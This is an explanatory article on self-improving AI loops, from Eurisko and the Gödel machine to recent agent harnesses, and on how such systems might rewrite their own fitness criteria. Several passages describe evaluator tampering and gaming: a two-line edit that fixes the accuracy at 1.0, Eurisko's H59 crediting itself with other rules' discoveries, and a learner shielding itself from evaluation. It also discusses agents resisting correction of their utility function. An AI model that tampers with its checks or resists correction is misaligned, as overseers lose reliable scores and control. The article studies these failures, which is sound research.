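# AI systems that rewrite their own selection procedure, archive rules or fitness criteria

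## How a self-improving loop decides what to keep

A self-improving AI system helps to produce better versions of itself. Most current examples are agents that run on a large language model. The system usually leaves the model unchanged and rewrites the harness, which is the code around the model. The harness includes prompts, tools, memory and control flow, and in some systems the scripts that score the results. I. J. Good speculated about machines that could design better machines as early as 1966. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will be beneficial. Working systems instead test each change by running the changed version on some tasks and comparing the scores.

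What a self-improving loop keeps depends heavily on how it compares candidate versions. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines self-improvement as always involving an evaluator that determines what "better" means. Nearly all the work it covers improves a system against a fixed evaluator outside that system. A few systems can also change the criteria, or the code that applies them. Once a system has changed the rule for what counts as an improvement, it is no longer obvious which rule should decide whether that change was an improvement.

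### One turn of the loop

The outer loop is the code that runs the process from start to finish. It works on an archive, which is a store of earlier versions of the system together with their scores. Each turn begins with parent selection, the rule that picks which stored version to modify next. Always taking the top scorer is the obvious rule, but the search can then get stuck on a version that has no better neighbours. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, use a softer one. It takes the average of the three best scores as a midpoint and gives every version in the archive a weight:

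weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − midpoint))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

A version's chance of becoming the next parent is its share of the total weight. Suppose the archive holds three versions that score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 and have four, one and zero children, respectively. The midpoint is 0.4, and the weights come to about 0.15, 0.25 and 0.27. The lowest-scoring version has the best chance, roughly 40%, because it has no children yet.

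Next, the meta agent, the part of the system that suggests changes, reads the parent's code and past results and writes a modified version. A separate task agent solves the actual tasks, though in some designs one program does both jobs. The outer loop runs the new version and passes its output to the evaluator, which is the program, benchmark or model that returns a score. The evaluator applies the fitness criterion, for instance "the share of these fifty programming problems for which all tests pass". Either the criterion or the evaluator can fail without the other. For example, a bug in the evaluation script can produce wrong scores even if the criterion is sensible.

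Evaluators also differ a good deal in how trustworthy they are. Chen and colleagues rank formal proof checkers as the most trustworthy, followed by tests and other feedback from running code, then learned judges such as a language model that grades answers, and last a model's own confidence in its work. They observe that the strength of demonstrated self-improvement roughly follows this order, though they present this as a qualitative pattern rather than a measured law.

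The acceptance rule then determines whether the loop keeps the new version. A strict rule keeps it only if it scores higher than its parent. The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the standard design with a fixed outer loop, keeps any version that compiles and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent. A low score only makes that version less likely to become a parent later. The outer loop stores the versions it keeps and begins the next turn. When the budget runs out, the researchers score the best version on a held-out test, a set of tasks not used in the search.

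In a typical system, the language model writes the proposed change and people write nearly everything else. The editable boundary separates what the system can rewrite from what it cannot. In the main *Hyperagents* experiments, the system could rewrite both its task agent and its meta agent, including prompts, tools, memory and the number of model calls. It could not change the evaluator, the task data, the underlying model, the number of turns or the parent selection rule. Zhang and colleagues say they fixed these parts for safety, to prevent evaluation gaming and to keep runs comparable.

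A system with a fixed rule of this kind can still be self-improving. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides each step into a procedure that the agent executes to produce a learning signal, such as a test result or a critique, and an update rule that turns the signal into a lasting change. Its definition requires the agent to generate the signal, but not to have written the update rule or be able to edit it.

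### Three kinds of rule a system might rewrite

A system that can edit its parent selection can change where it searches. For example, it might drop the formula above and always build on the newest version. This could waste a lot of computing time, but it doesn't change the scores already in the archive. A version that solved 60% of the tasks keeps that score, so people can compare the best score before and after the edit to see whether the new rule helped.

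Archive and acceptance rules determine which versions survive. A system that deletes all but its five best versions saves space, but it may discard a mediocre one whose descendants would have outperformed the rest. That loss is harder to repair than a poor choice of parent, since the outer loop cannot return to a deleted version. A system could also weaken its acceptance rule until it admits anything. The scores of the surviving versions still keep their meaning in both cases if the evaluator does not change.

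Editing the fitness criterion is more serious than editing the other rules because those rules usually depend on its scores. Version A can beat version B under one criterion and lose under another, so an edit can reverse the ranking of the whole archive without any version behaving differently. Scores from before and after the edit also can't be compared directly. If the best score was 0.8 under the old criterion and is 0.9 under the new one, the increase is not evidence of progress.

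In practice, if the parent selection code is in the same directory as the file of scores, a system allowed to edit one may also be able to edit the other.

### Who judges a new criterion?

A small example shows the difficulty. A program is given ten questions and scored on the share of the ten that it gets right. The old version answers all ten, gets six right and scores 0.6. The meta agent then proposes a version that skips questions when its confidence is low, along with a new criterion, the share of attempted questions answered correctly. The new version attempts three questions, gets all three right and scores 1.0 on the new criterion.

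| Judge of the change | Old version | New version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old criterion: right answers out of ten | 0.6 | 0.3 | Reject |
| New criterion: right answers out of those attempted | 0.6 | 1.0 | Accept |
| Fixed third standard: +1 for right, −1 for wrong, 0 for silence | 2 | 3 | Accept |

Judging the change by the old criterion is cautious, and here it blocks the change. But the old criterion scores a wrong answer and no answer as equally bad. That is a poor measure if the questions are about drug doses, and no number of results scored under it will expose the flaw. Chen and colleagues call the general problem frame lock-in: a loop can be honest and stable and still pursue an objective that is no longer worth pursuing. Detecting this requires a perspective outside the loop's own criteria. They concede that the evidence for frame lock-in is scattered and that there has been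 little research on it.

The change passes easily under the new criterion, but so would much worse ones. For example, a version that attempts only the easiest question also scores 1.0. The proposer could always have picked a criterion that its own version satisfies, so a high score under that criterion is very weak evidence of improvement. A bad criterion can also do harm without any attempt to cheat. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a case from SEAR, a system in which agents explore on their own in simulation. One run saved a success checker that was wrong on 91% of the 699 later attempts it marked as successful. That run ended with a success rate of 4.6%, while two sibling runs without the checker reached 15.5% and 23.6%. Three runs are too few to establish how much of the gap the checker caused, but they illustrate how an evaluator's errors can spread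 when its verdicts determine which experience the system keeps.

Under the third standard in the table, the loop keeps the silent version and rejects the one that answers a single easy question, which would score only 1. This seems sensible, but it depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty is half a point, the old version scores 4 and the silent version still scores 3, so the loop keeps the old one. The silent version wins only when the penalty is more than three quarters of a point. An external standard therefore still contains a judgement about what matters. Its advantage is that somebody made that judgement before seeing the results, and the system cannot alter it.

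Such a standard can also test the criterion directly. People might rank a few hundred pairs of answer sheets and check which criterion agrees with their rankings more often. A fixed set of trusted labels or tests that the system cannot influence is called an anchor. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system that promotes a new evaluator only after checking it against an external anchor. The labels must come from another source because, as *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* points out, testing an evaluator only on labels it helped to select is circular. Using an anchor as the fitness criterion from the start would usually take too much work, since people can rank a few hundred pairs but not the output of every version on every turn.

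### What a fixed evaluator cannot guarantee

A loop may still be unsafe even if nobody touches the evaluator. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) models the loop as a sequence of programs that must pass a gate. The gate must always halt and either accept or reject a program, but it may be unable to compute the program's true quality.

Their first theorem is that, in full generality, no automatic gate can both accept every real improvement and reject everything else. The proof constructs a candidate program that runs the gate on itself, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. Suppose the desired output is 1 and the current program outputs 0. Accepting the candidate is a mistake because it then also outputs 0, and rejecting it is a mistake because it then outputs 1. This is a worst-case result that depends on unlimited running time.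 With a time limit and a finite list of proposals, the gate can test every proposal and identify exactly which ones are improvements, but only according to the score it measures.

Their second construction is closer to everyday practice. It has six tasks and an evaluator with a fixed time limit. The first version solves all six tasks correctly but too slowly, so its measured score is 0 and its true score is 6. The next version solves one task quickly, four slowly and one not at all, so its measured score is 1 and its true score is 5. Two more such steps bring both scores to 3. The gate has accepted three "improvements", and the system can now solve only half the tasks it could at the start. This happens without an adversary or any change to the evaluator. Moser and colleagues suggest periodically re-testing with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss. Their example proves that such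 a decline is possible but doesn't show how common it is.

### Tampering, gaming and legitimate revision

Evaluator tampering means changing how the system measures, records or compares results so that the score rises without the work improving. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) gives an example in which two lines in a large, mostly harmless edit replace the computed accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it. The paper defines tampering without reference to the model's intent, and an auditor identifies it by comparing the code before and after the change. Besides the scoring script, the paper examines how the harness runs, evaluates and selects versions, records results and passes material on to later turns.

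A false score affects which version the loop picks as the next parent. Suppose an archive holds three childless versions that score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. Under the *Hyperagents* rule for choosing parents, each of the two weaker versions has a 28% chance of being picked. If one of them is falsely recorded as scoring 1.0, its chance rises to about 77%, and its children may inherit the edit that produced the false score.

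A strong evaluator offers no protection if the system can edit the specification. *L3M* (2026) presents a harness with machine-checked guarantees and notes that the build fails if a change breaks one of the theorems, but not if the change rewrites the theorem. An agent could therefore weaken the theorem and still get a valid proof.

Evaluation gaming exploits an evaluator's weaknesses without changing the evaluator. If a robot moves a camera so that its slipping grip is out of view, the program that checks for a successful grasp is unchanged but gives the wrong result. Editing that program would be tampering. The distinction depends on what counts as part of the evaluator, and someone who included the camera's position could reasonably call both cases tampering.

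Legitimate revision and tampering can look much the same in the code. Suppose the answer key for a maths question says 0.5 and the test script marks "1/2" as wrong. A system that repairs the script raises its own score without solving anything new. The repair is legitimate because the script now measures what its designers meant it to measure, and other people can confirm this without relying on the system's own account. Re-scoring older versions helps, since any that answered "1/2" should gain too, but it is not a sufficient test. In the example of the ten questions, the new version stayed ahead even after the old one was re-scored under the new criterion, and only an outside standard could show whether it deserved that lead.

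The label "self-improving" is little help in deciding how far to trust a reported gain. Zhang and colleagues observe in *Hyperagents* that every implemented system has some parts it cannot change, if only its hardware and its objective, so readers need to know what the system could edit and what judged the edit.

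## Eurisko: heuristics that could edit their own worth

Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976 and developed over the following six years, could edit almost every part of itself, including the numbers that rated its own rules. It became famous for designing the fleets that won a national wargame tournament in 1981 and 1982, but Lenat also applied it to mathematics, programming and chip design. Its predecessor, AM, explored mathematics with heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding promising ideas. AM could invent new mathematical concepts but not new heuristics, and Lenat at first blamed its eventual failure on this. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat explains that the new program treated heuristics as one more subject to investigate.

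### Heuristics as editable records

Eurisko stored each concept as a unit, a record with named fields called slots. The unit for set union, for example, had a slot for the classes it belonged to and a slot called Worth, with the value 650 on a scale from 0 to 1000. Heuristics were units too, with slots for when they applied and what they did. A heuristic that could modify the unit for a mathematical operation could therefore modify another heuristic in the same way.

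Some units had two ratings, Worth and MyWorth. In the wargame, an energy gun's Worth, which rated it as a weapon, fell from 500 to 100 because simulated ships that relied on it kept losing. Its MyWorth, which rated the unit's usefulness to the program, fell from 500 to 400 because Eurisko had spent time looking for analogies between this gun and other weapons and found little. For heuristics, Lenat refers simply to Worth.

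Worth influenced what the program did next. Eurisko's outer loop picked a topic such as number theory, then a task within that topic, then heuristics to apply to the task. Tasks had priorities based on the reasons for doing them. When several heuristics applied, those that were more specific, faster or higher in Worth took precedence, other things being equal. A highly rated heuristic was therefore more likely to be applied before the task's time ran out. Very general methods such as hill climbing rarely produced a useful result, and their Worths ended up fairly low.

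Lenat describes one sequence in which this worked as he intended. Eurisko had often used a heuristic called H12 successfully, so another heuristic proposed generalising it. A third did so by replacing AND with OR in H12's quick relevance test. The new version passed that test much more often, but it was actually relevant no more often than before and saved no noticeable time. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, including one against replacing AND with OR in a condition. It gave each of these only some chance of being followed, tracked their results and eventually kept two. Eurisko thus used heuristics to decide which changes to keep, whereas later systems use a fixed acceptance rule.

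Lenat also stored the outer loop as units so that the program could rewrite it, but he reports that this "has always resulted in bugs". The successful edits were to concepts, heuristics and the set of available slots. In about 500 hours of work on set theory and number theory, Eurisko evaluated a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them as interesting, which people later confirmed. Those 200 included 11 valuable heuristics and 7 useful kinds of slot, but no powerful heuristic specific to either field.

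### The rule that listed itself as a discoverer

One of the first heuristics Eurisko synthesised, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat's group examined it and could not see why. After monitoring it closely, they found that whenever the program made a conjecture with high worth, H59 added its own name to the conjecture's list of discoverers.

Lenat does not give the formula that turned discoveries into Worth, but any formula that rewards every listed discoverer favours a rule like H59. Suppose each discoverer of a good conjecture gains 10 points, and ten other heuristics find five good conjectures each. Each of those heuristics gains 50 points and H59 gains 500. The conjectures are as good as before, but the ratings no longer show which heuristics produced them. This was tampering rather than gaming, because H59 altered a record that the evaluation depended on. The tampering required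 only a program that generates new rules and favours those credited with successful results, not an intention to cheat.

Eurisko synthesised another heuristic, which was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. This rule also applied to itself, and Eurisko happened to eliminate it among the first. Lenat calls this lucky, because if Eurisko had reached it last, the program would already have deleted every other heuristic it had synthesised. The fault in this case was in a rule about what to keep, not in a false rating.

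### Lenat's protected code

Lenat found tricks like H59's particularly difficult to prevent. The heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, so they could have changed any safeguard written there. He settled on a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

He does not list what the protected code contained. It must at least have included the safeguards, but protecting the code that awards Worth would not have been enough. If that code rewarded every name on a list of discoverers and H59 could still write to the list, H59 would have kept its Worth of 999. The protected part would also have had to control which heuristics could add a name, or check each name against a record of which heuristic had created the conjecture. Eurisko logged the new units that each rule created, so it had the information for such a check. A program cannot improve code that is protected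 from it, but this was probably a small loss for Eurisko, given how its attempts to rewrite its own control code had gone.

Lenat also evaluated the heuristics himself. During the wargame runs he reviewed the results after every 12 hours or so of machine time, removed heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first tournament win and Eurisko 40%. His supervision probably kept many bad rules from spreading, but a high Worth at the end of such a run partly reflects his opinion and is not independent evidence that a heuristic was good.

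### How well documented the episodes are

Lenat was a first-hand witness and had little reason to invent a defect in his own program, but his paper gives H59 and the self-deleting heuristic only about a paragraph each. He prints neither rule, gives no logs or dates, and does not say how often such things happened. His remark that this "generic type" of trick was hard to prevent suggests that he saw variants of H59, but he describes only one.

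Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984) reassessed where the two programs' power came from, not whether the ratings could be trusted. Lenat's 1983 paper had already offered an explanation for that power. Both programs were written in Lisp, in which short pieces of code correspond closely to mathematical ideas, so a small random edit to one concept often produced another meaningful concept. Heuristics at first consisted of two large blocks of code, and edits to those nearly always produced rubbish. Over the years Lenat split the blocks into many specialised slots, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3, and the edits began to produce useful heuristics. The same change may have made H59 easier to produce by chance, since an instruction to add a name to a list is very short.

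Contemporaries disagreed about how thorough this follow-up was. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) called Lenat's attempts to explain AM's problems something of a novelty in a field that usually abandons a project after a handful of examples. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up studies to find the causes of its successes and failures.

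For decades, outsiders could not easily check any of this. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, by White_Flame, describes how the code of both programs turned up in public archives in 2023. According to this account, Lenat had kept Eurisko's code to himself, and implementation details were carefully kept out of the published papers. The repository *EURISKO*, by seveno4, now offers a version that runs in Medley Interlisp, a surviving form of the Lisp system Lenat used. A researcher could search it for the protected code, find out how discoveries raised Worth and test whether a rule like H59 climbs to 999. Without such checks, the evidence for both episodes is Lenat's own account. A negative result would be hard to interpret, though, because the recovered copy may not be the version in which H59 arose.

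### The success-story algorithm

In the 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber worked on learners that can change the way they change themselves. His *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (1994) proposed keeping only self-modifications that bring more reward per unit of time. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes the method in full.

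The learner's policy is typically a table of probabilities for its next action. Some actions change the table, and they can also change the probability of making further changes. Before each change, the algorithm saves the old entries. At occasional checkpoints, it compares rates of reward and restores the old entries wherever a change has not raised the rate. It counts time over the learner's whole life without resets, including time spent on learning and testing.

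Let R(t) be the total reward up to time t, and let t1, t2 and so on be the earlier checkpoints, in order, whose subsequent changes are still in force. After each checkpoint the following must hold:

R(t) / t < (R(t) − R(t1)) / (t − t1) < (R(t) − R(t2)) / (t − t2) < …

The reward rate since each surviving set of changes must be higher than the rate since the set before it, and the rate since the oldest set must be higher than the average over the learner's whole life. The algorithm undoes changes, newest set first, until both conditions hold.

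Suppose a learner has earned 20 units of reward by time 100 and then makes change A. By time 200 the total is 50. The reward rate since A is 30/100, or 0.30, compared with 0.25 over the learner's whole life, so A stays. The learner then makes change B, and by time 300 the total is 76.

| Measured from | Reward since then | Time since then | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of life | 76 | 300 | 0.253 |
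| Change A | 56 | 200 | 0.280 |
| Change B | 26 | 100 | 0.260 |

B's rate is better than the whole life's but worse than A's, so the algorithm restores the entries that B replaced. It then tests A, which stays because 0.280 is more than 0.253.

### What the learner could and could not influence

Rewards may arrive long after the change that led to them, so no checkpoint schedule suits every task. Schmidhuber and colleagues let the learner influence the timing. In one of their implementations, the instruction that ends a series of self-modifications also sets how many more non-zero rewards must arrive before the next checkpoint. They note that the learner can use this to protect itself temporarily from evaluation and from having its changes undone. In their reported experiment with this implementation, they fixed the number at five, leaving the learner in control only of when a series ended.

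A well-timed checkpoint can make a poor change look good. If B's first ten steps bring in 6 units of reward, a checkpoint at time 210 gives B a rate of 0.6, and the algorithm keeps it. But each later checkpoint covers everything since the change, so by time 300 the rate has fallen to 0.26 and the algorithm removes B. Delay doesn't help a bad change for long, because the waiting time counts in the rate's denominator.

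The design allows some undeserved credit. All changes made between two checkpoints are kept or undone together, so a useless change can survive alongside a useful one. An early change also gets credit for rewards earned after later changes, because it may have helped make those changes possible. H59 similarly benefited from the work of other heuristics, but it could also write to the record that determined its rating. None of the instructions in the 1997 experiment writes to the reward total or the saved entries, so no change can show a higher reward rate than the learner as a whole earned.

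The best evidence that undoing changes helps comes from a maze with seven increasingly difficult goals. Schmidhuber and colleagues ran the same fixed learning algorithm with and without the success-story check, choosing the best learning rate for each. When the learner carried its experience over from one set of goals to the next, the check cut the total search from about 1.82 million steps to 0.87 million, and the number of changes left in force from 996 to 63. In one case the policy had become too specialised in reaching the fifth goal, and undoing some of those changes sped up the search for the sixth.

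In a separate experiment, the learner could also modify how it modified itself. It learned to compute (x + y − z) to the eighth power after about 100 million trials, which the paper estimates was about a billion times faster than random search. It made roughly 500,000 self-modifications, of which about 200 remained at the end. This result is weaker evidence about the effect of the check itself, because the learner had practised on four easier functions first and the paper reports no run without the check.

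The criterion also cannot separate the effect of a change from everything else that happened after it. Suppose the tasks in the worked example become harder and the total reward at time 600 is only 112. The rate since A is then 92/500, or 0.184, which is below the rate of 0.187 over the whole life, so the algorithm removes A even if the learner would have done worse without it. Schmidhuber and colleagues accept that the method makes little sense where rewards keep falling whatever the learner does. They also note that a learner can satisfy the inequality trivially by never changing anything. They say their method improves on Lenat's approach, which they describe as needing occasional human input about which concepts are interesting, by measuring how each change affects later learning.

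A harmful change stays in effect until a checkpoint detects it, and restoring the old policy does not recover the lost reward or undo what the learner did in the meantime. Schmidhuber (2011), in *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*, names the proof-based Gödel machine as more recent work.

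## The Gödel machine: rewriting allowed only after a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any of its own software, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected reward. The success-story algorithm, by contrast, evaluates a change after making it. The Gödel machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that formulas of arithmetic can refer to themselves. The design has no archive and no parent selection, because only one version of the machine exists at a time. Its fitness criterion is a utility function, its evaluator is a proof checker, and its acceptance rule is the proof requirement.

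### The initial program and its axioms

People write the machine's first program, p(1). One part of it, e(1), interacts with the environment and can be any existing learning algorithm, even a poor one. The rest searches for proofs, and the two parts share the computer's time. The search uses a formal system, A, which consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them.

The axioms have to cover everything that affects whether a rewrite would be worthwhile. Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory. Reward axioms define which inputs count as reward and what resources each instruction uses. Environment axioms state people's assumptions about the outside world, which may be only that the true probability distribution belongs to a given set. Other axioms cover the utility function, the initial contents of the memory (including the text of p(1) itself),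 and ordinary arithmetic and probability. A program can contain its own description by using the same kind of technique that lets programs print their own code.

The environment axioms are the most open to dispute. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that a proof-based agent must assume prior probabilities for its environment, and that these are arbitrary, so its proofs about the world are no more reliable than statistical calculations. Schmidhuber answers a related worry, that formal proof makes no sense in an uncertain world, by pointing out that the axioms can include probability theory. This answers that worry well, but it doesn't make the assumed probabilities less arbitrary.

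### How the machine looks for proofs

The searcher runs many small programs, called proof techniques, that write proofs. They can lengthen a proof only through a few built-in instructions, such as appending an axiom, applying a rule to two earlier theorems, or recording the observed contents of some memory cells as a fact. A bad proof technique can therefore waste time but cannot produce an invalid proof. Proof techniques can also write a program, called switchprog, that would carry out a candidate rewrite.

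Each proof technique starts with a probability, and shorter ones have higher probabilities. In phase i, the searcher runs every technique whose probability P is at least 1/2^i, for up to 2^i × P steps. Suppose a technique has probability 1/8 and needs 1,000 steps to finish its proof. It gets 512 steps in phase 12, which is too few, and 1,024 in phase 13. By the end of phase 13, the searcher has used at most about 16,000 steps across all techniques, roughly 16 times as many as running that technique alone would take.

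Schmidhuber proves that this search is optimal up to a constant factor, but the constant can be enormous. A technique made of 100 binary instructions has a probability of 1/2^100, which slows the search by a factor of more than 10^30. The machine may later replace the searcher with a faster one, but the original searcher must first find the proof that permits this.

### The theorem that permits a switch

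Before it can run switchprog, the machine must prove a target theorem of this form:

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

Here t₁ is the time step at which the switch would happen, s(t₁) is the full state of the machine at that time, and Env(t₁) is the state of the environment. The switchbit is a single bit that is normally 0, and setting it to 1 hands control to switchprog. The symbol ⊕ means "the same state, but with this bit set as shown". The utility u is usually the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life:

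u(s, Env) = E_μ[r(time) + r(time + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

Here, r(time) is the reward at the current step and T is the last step of the machine's life. E_μ is the expected value when the environment reacts according to μ, one of the distributions the environment axioms allow. The bar means "given the current state of the machine and the environment". The theorem is therefore that running switchprog at t₁ leads to more expected reward than continuing with the present program.

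An instruction called check compares the last line of each proof with this form. If the line matches and there is still time before t₁, the instruction sets the switchbit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed and starts switchprog. In the initial program, nothing else can set that bit or start a rewrite.

The right-hand side of the inequality includes the reward from any rewrite the machine would find later if it kept running its present program and searching, so it can be higher than the reward from never changing. Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left and earns 1 unit of reward per step. A candidate rewrite takes 50 steps to install, during which the machine earns nothing, and then earns 1.2 units per step. Switching would yield 950 × 1.2 = 1,140, compared with 1,000 if the machine never changed. But suppose that after 100 more steps of searching it would find a rewrite that earns 2 units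 per step and also takes 50 steps to install. Continuing then yields 100 + 850 × 2 = 1,800, so the inequality is false and the machine should wait. If the better rewrite were 800 steps away, continuing would yield only 800 + 150 × 2 = 1,100, and the machine should switch at once.

### The optimality claim

Schmidhuber builds his global optimality theorem on this feature. Given a formalisable utility function and a consistent system A, any rewrite that follows from a proof of the target theorem has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The machine can only switch now or continue, and continuing includes every alternative that the searcher would find later. A proof that switching is better therefore covers them all. It also covers what the new program will do, including any further rewrites, so the machine needs no separate proof about how it improves its own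 improvements.

A rewrite is "globally optimal" only compared with what this particular machine and searcher would otherwise go on to do, so a much better program may exist that the searcher would take too long to find. Consistent axioms are also not enough to guarantee a real gain, because they can still be false of the actual hardware and environment. With a false axiom that pressing a certain lever always yields reward, the machine can validly prove that it should delete most of its software and press the lever forever.

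The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a proof. Schmidhuber accepts that it must ignore any improvement it cannot prove, and that for some environments and utility functions it can never prove a target theorem. The design is therefore consistent with the result of Moser and colleagues that no automatic gate can accept every real improvement and reject every other change. A Gödel machine with true axioms rejects every change that isn't an improvement, but it also misses many real improvements. Schmidhuber replies that people cannot do much either if no proof exists. However, engineers routinely adopt useful changes because of test results, without proving anything.

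### What the machine can rewrite, and by which standard

Once switchprog has control, it can rewrite all of the software. It cannot change the rules by which the hardware operates or the few items the hardware reserves, such as the clock.

| Part | Can the machine rewrite it? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Problem solver | Yes | Proof of a gain under the current utility function |
| Proof searcher | Yes, and it can delete it | The same proof, with the effect on later rewrites included |
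| Axioms | Yes | Proof that the new axioms are better, judged by the old ones |
| Utility function and target theorem | Yes | Proof that the new ones are better, judged by the old ones |
| Clock and rules of the hardware | No | None |

Schmidhuber has modest changes to the axioms in mind. The machine might add theorems it has already derived, or replace the original axioms with them, to shorten later proofs. Deleting the proof searcher can be the right choice when the best behaviour is to repeat one simple action as fast as possible.

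The Gödel machine always evaluates a changed criterion by the old one, which normally blocks a change to the utility function. Suppose the current function is the number of deliveries and a candidate function is the number of kilometres driven. The rewritten machine would drive long detours and make fewer deliveries. The target theorem would therefore be false, because both of its sides are measured in deliveries. A "bogus" function that assigns huge rewards fails in the same way, because those rewards don't exist under the old function.

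Switching to a new utility function can still score higher under the old one. This would happen if the new function ranked every option identically and took less time to compute, or if it favoured kilometres but somebody had credibly offered a thousand deliveries to any machine that adopted it. Schmidhuber mentions a relaxed version of the target theorem, with "≥" in place of ">", which allows any change that provably does no harm. Under that version, the machine could also alter how its utility function treats situations that will provably never arise.

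### When an agent changes its own utility function

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) studied the same issue for any agent that plans ahead, whether or not it proves anything. In their model, each action combines a move in the outside world with a choice of the utility function (or policy) that the agent will use from the next step on. They compare three ways such an agent might value its future.

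A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment. Ignorant and realistic agents both score the future with their current utility function. An ignorant agent assumes that its current policy will keep choosing its actions even if it modifies itself, while a realistic agent takes into account that the modified agent will choose the later actions.

The example is a chess program that receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move and discovers a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose each move's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous move's, so that a constant reward of c per move is worth c / (1 − 0.9) = 10c in total. Suppose also that careful play earns 0.6 per move on average, and that a program that no longer has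 an incentive to play well earns 0.1.

| Type of agent | Value of keeping its utility | Value of changing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Change |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keep |

The hedonistic agent counts 1 for every future move, which gives the maximum of 10. The ignorant agent sees no difference because it expects to keep playing carefully in both cases. The realistic agent counts 0.6 for the present move and 0.9 × 1 for all the careless moves that follow, for a total of 1.5. Only the realistic agent accurately forecasts how the chess would go after the change.

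Everitt and colleagues prove the general versions of these results. One optimal policy for a hedonistic agent is to always set its utility to 1. An ignorant agent may modify itself by accident, since it assigns the same value whether or not it does. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it adopts through self-modification is also optimal by its original utility function. This proof covers only the situations the agent actually reaches. It also assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do and plans perfectly, which no real system does. Everitt and colleagues call the good performance of realistic agents nearly tautological, so the useful part of their work is probably the account of how the other two designs go wrong.

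The Gödel machine's target theorem is of the realistic kind because it uses the present utility function on both sides of the comparison and includes the effects of running the new code. The machine therefore has the drawbacks that Everitt and colleagues list for realistic agents. If the designers specified the utility function wrongly, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they intended the function to change as the agent learns, the agent has a reason to stop learning and keep the function as it is. Both are examples of the frame lock-in that Chen, Wang and Qu describe in their survey.

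Protecting the utility function doesn't protect the measurements it depends on. Everitt and colleagues note that their result does not stop the chess agent from altering the chessboard program so that it reports a high reward without a win. The Gödel machine, whose utility is a sum of reward inputs, has the same gap. In one example, Schmidhuber assumes that only external inputs can change the two memory cells that hold the reward signal. This would stop a rewrite like Eurisko's H59, which added its name to a list inside the program. It would not stop the machine from interfering with whatever sends the signal. If the machine could prove from its axioms that such interference would increase its expected utility, the target theorem would permit it.

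### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Some rewrites that ought to be easy to approve are difficult for a different reason. Suppose a rewrite would produce a successor that reasons from the same axioms, A, but faster. The present machine cannot predict the successor's later rewrites in detail, only that the successor will first prove from A that each one is good. To conclude that those rewrites will in fact be good, the present machine must be able to infer that a statement is true from the fact that A proves it.

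Löb's theorem severely restricts that step. If a formal system with enough arithmetic can prove "if this system proves S, then S is true", it can already prove S. The machine can therefore take the step only for statements it can prove directly. It cannot take the step in general for the successor's future conclusions, which it needs to rely on.

The proof uses a self-referential sentence. Assume that A proves "if A proves S, then S", and let L be a sentence equivalent to "if A proves L, then S". The following argument can be carried out inside A. If A proves L, then A also proves that it proves L, and from those two facts it derives S. So if A proves L, then A proves S, and by the assumption S is true. A has therefore proved "if A proves L, then S", which is equivalent to L. So A proves L, and therefore also proves S.

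Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, applied this to agents that build other agents. An agent can still approve a successor that reasons from weaker axioms. Let A0 be ordinary arithmetic, let A1 be A0 plus the assumption that whatever A0 proves is true, and define A2 and A3 in the same way. An agent that uses A3 can approve one that uses A2, which can approve one that uses A1, which can approve one that uses A0. This third successor has no extra axioms left, so it cannot approve another in this way. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems facing agents that are part of their own environment, states that agents who trust their future selves because they trust the output of their own reasoning are inconsistent.

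The obstacle affects how often the machine can find a proof, but it doesn't refute the optimality theorem, which applies only once the machine has one. Some rewrites avoid the obstacle. A change that frees computing time for the problem solver is valuable because of the reward the solver obtains, and the machine can prove this without assuming that its future proofs are sound. Schmidhuber suggests that it may also be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. Löb's theorem seems to make that harder, because a faster searcher is valuable mainly for the later rewrites it will prove useful, and the machine can count those as gains only if it assumes that whatever it proves is true.

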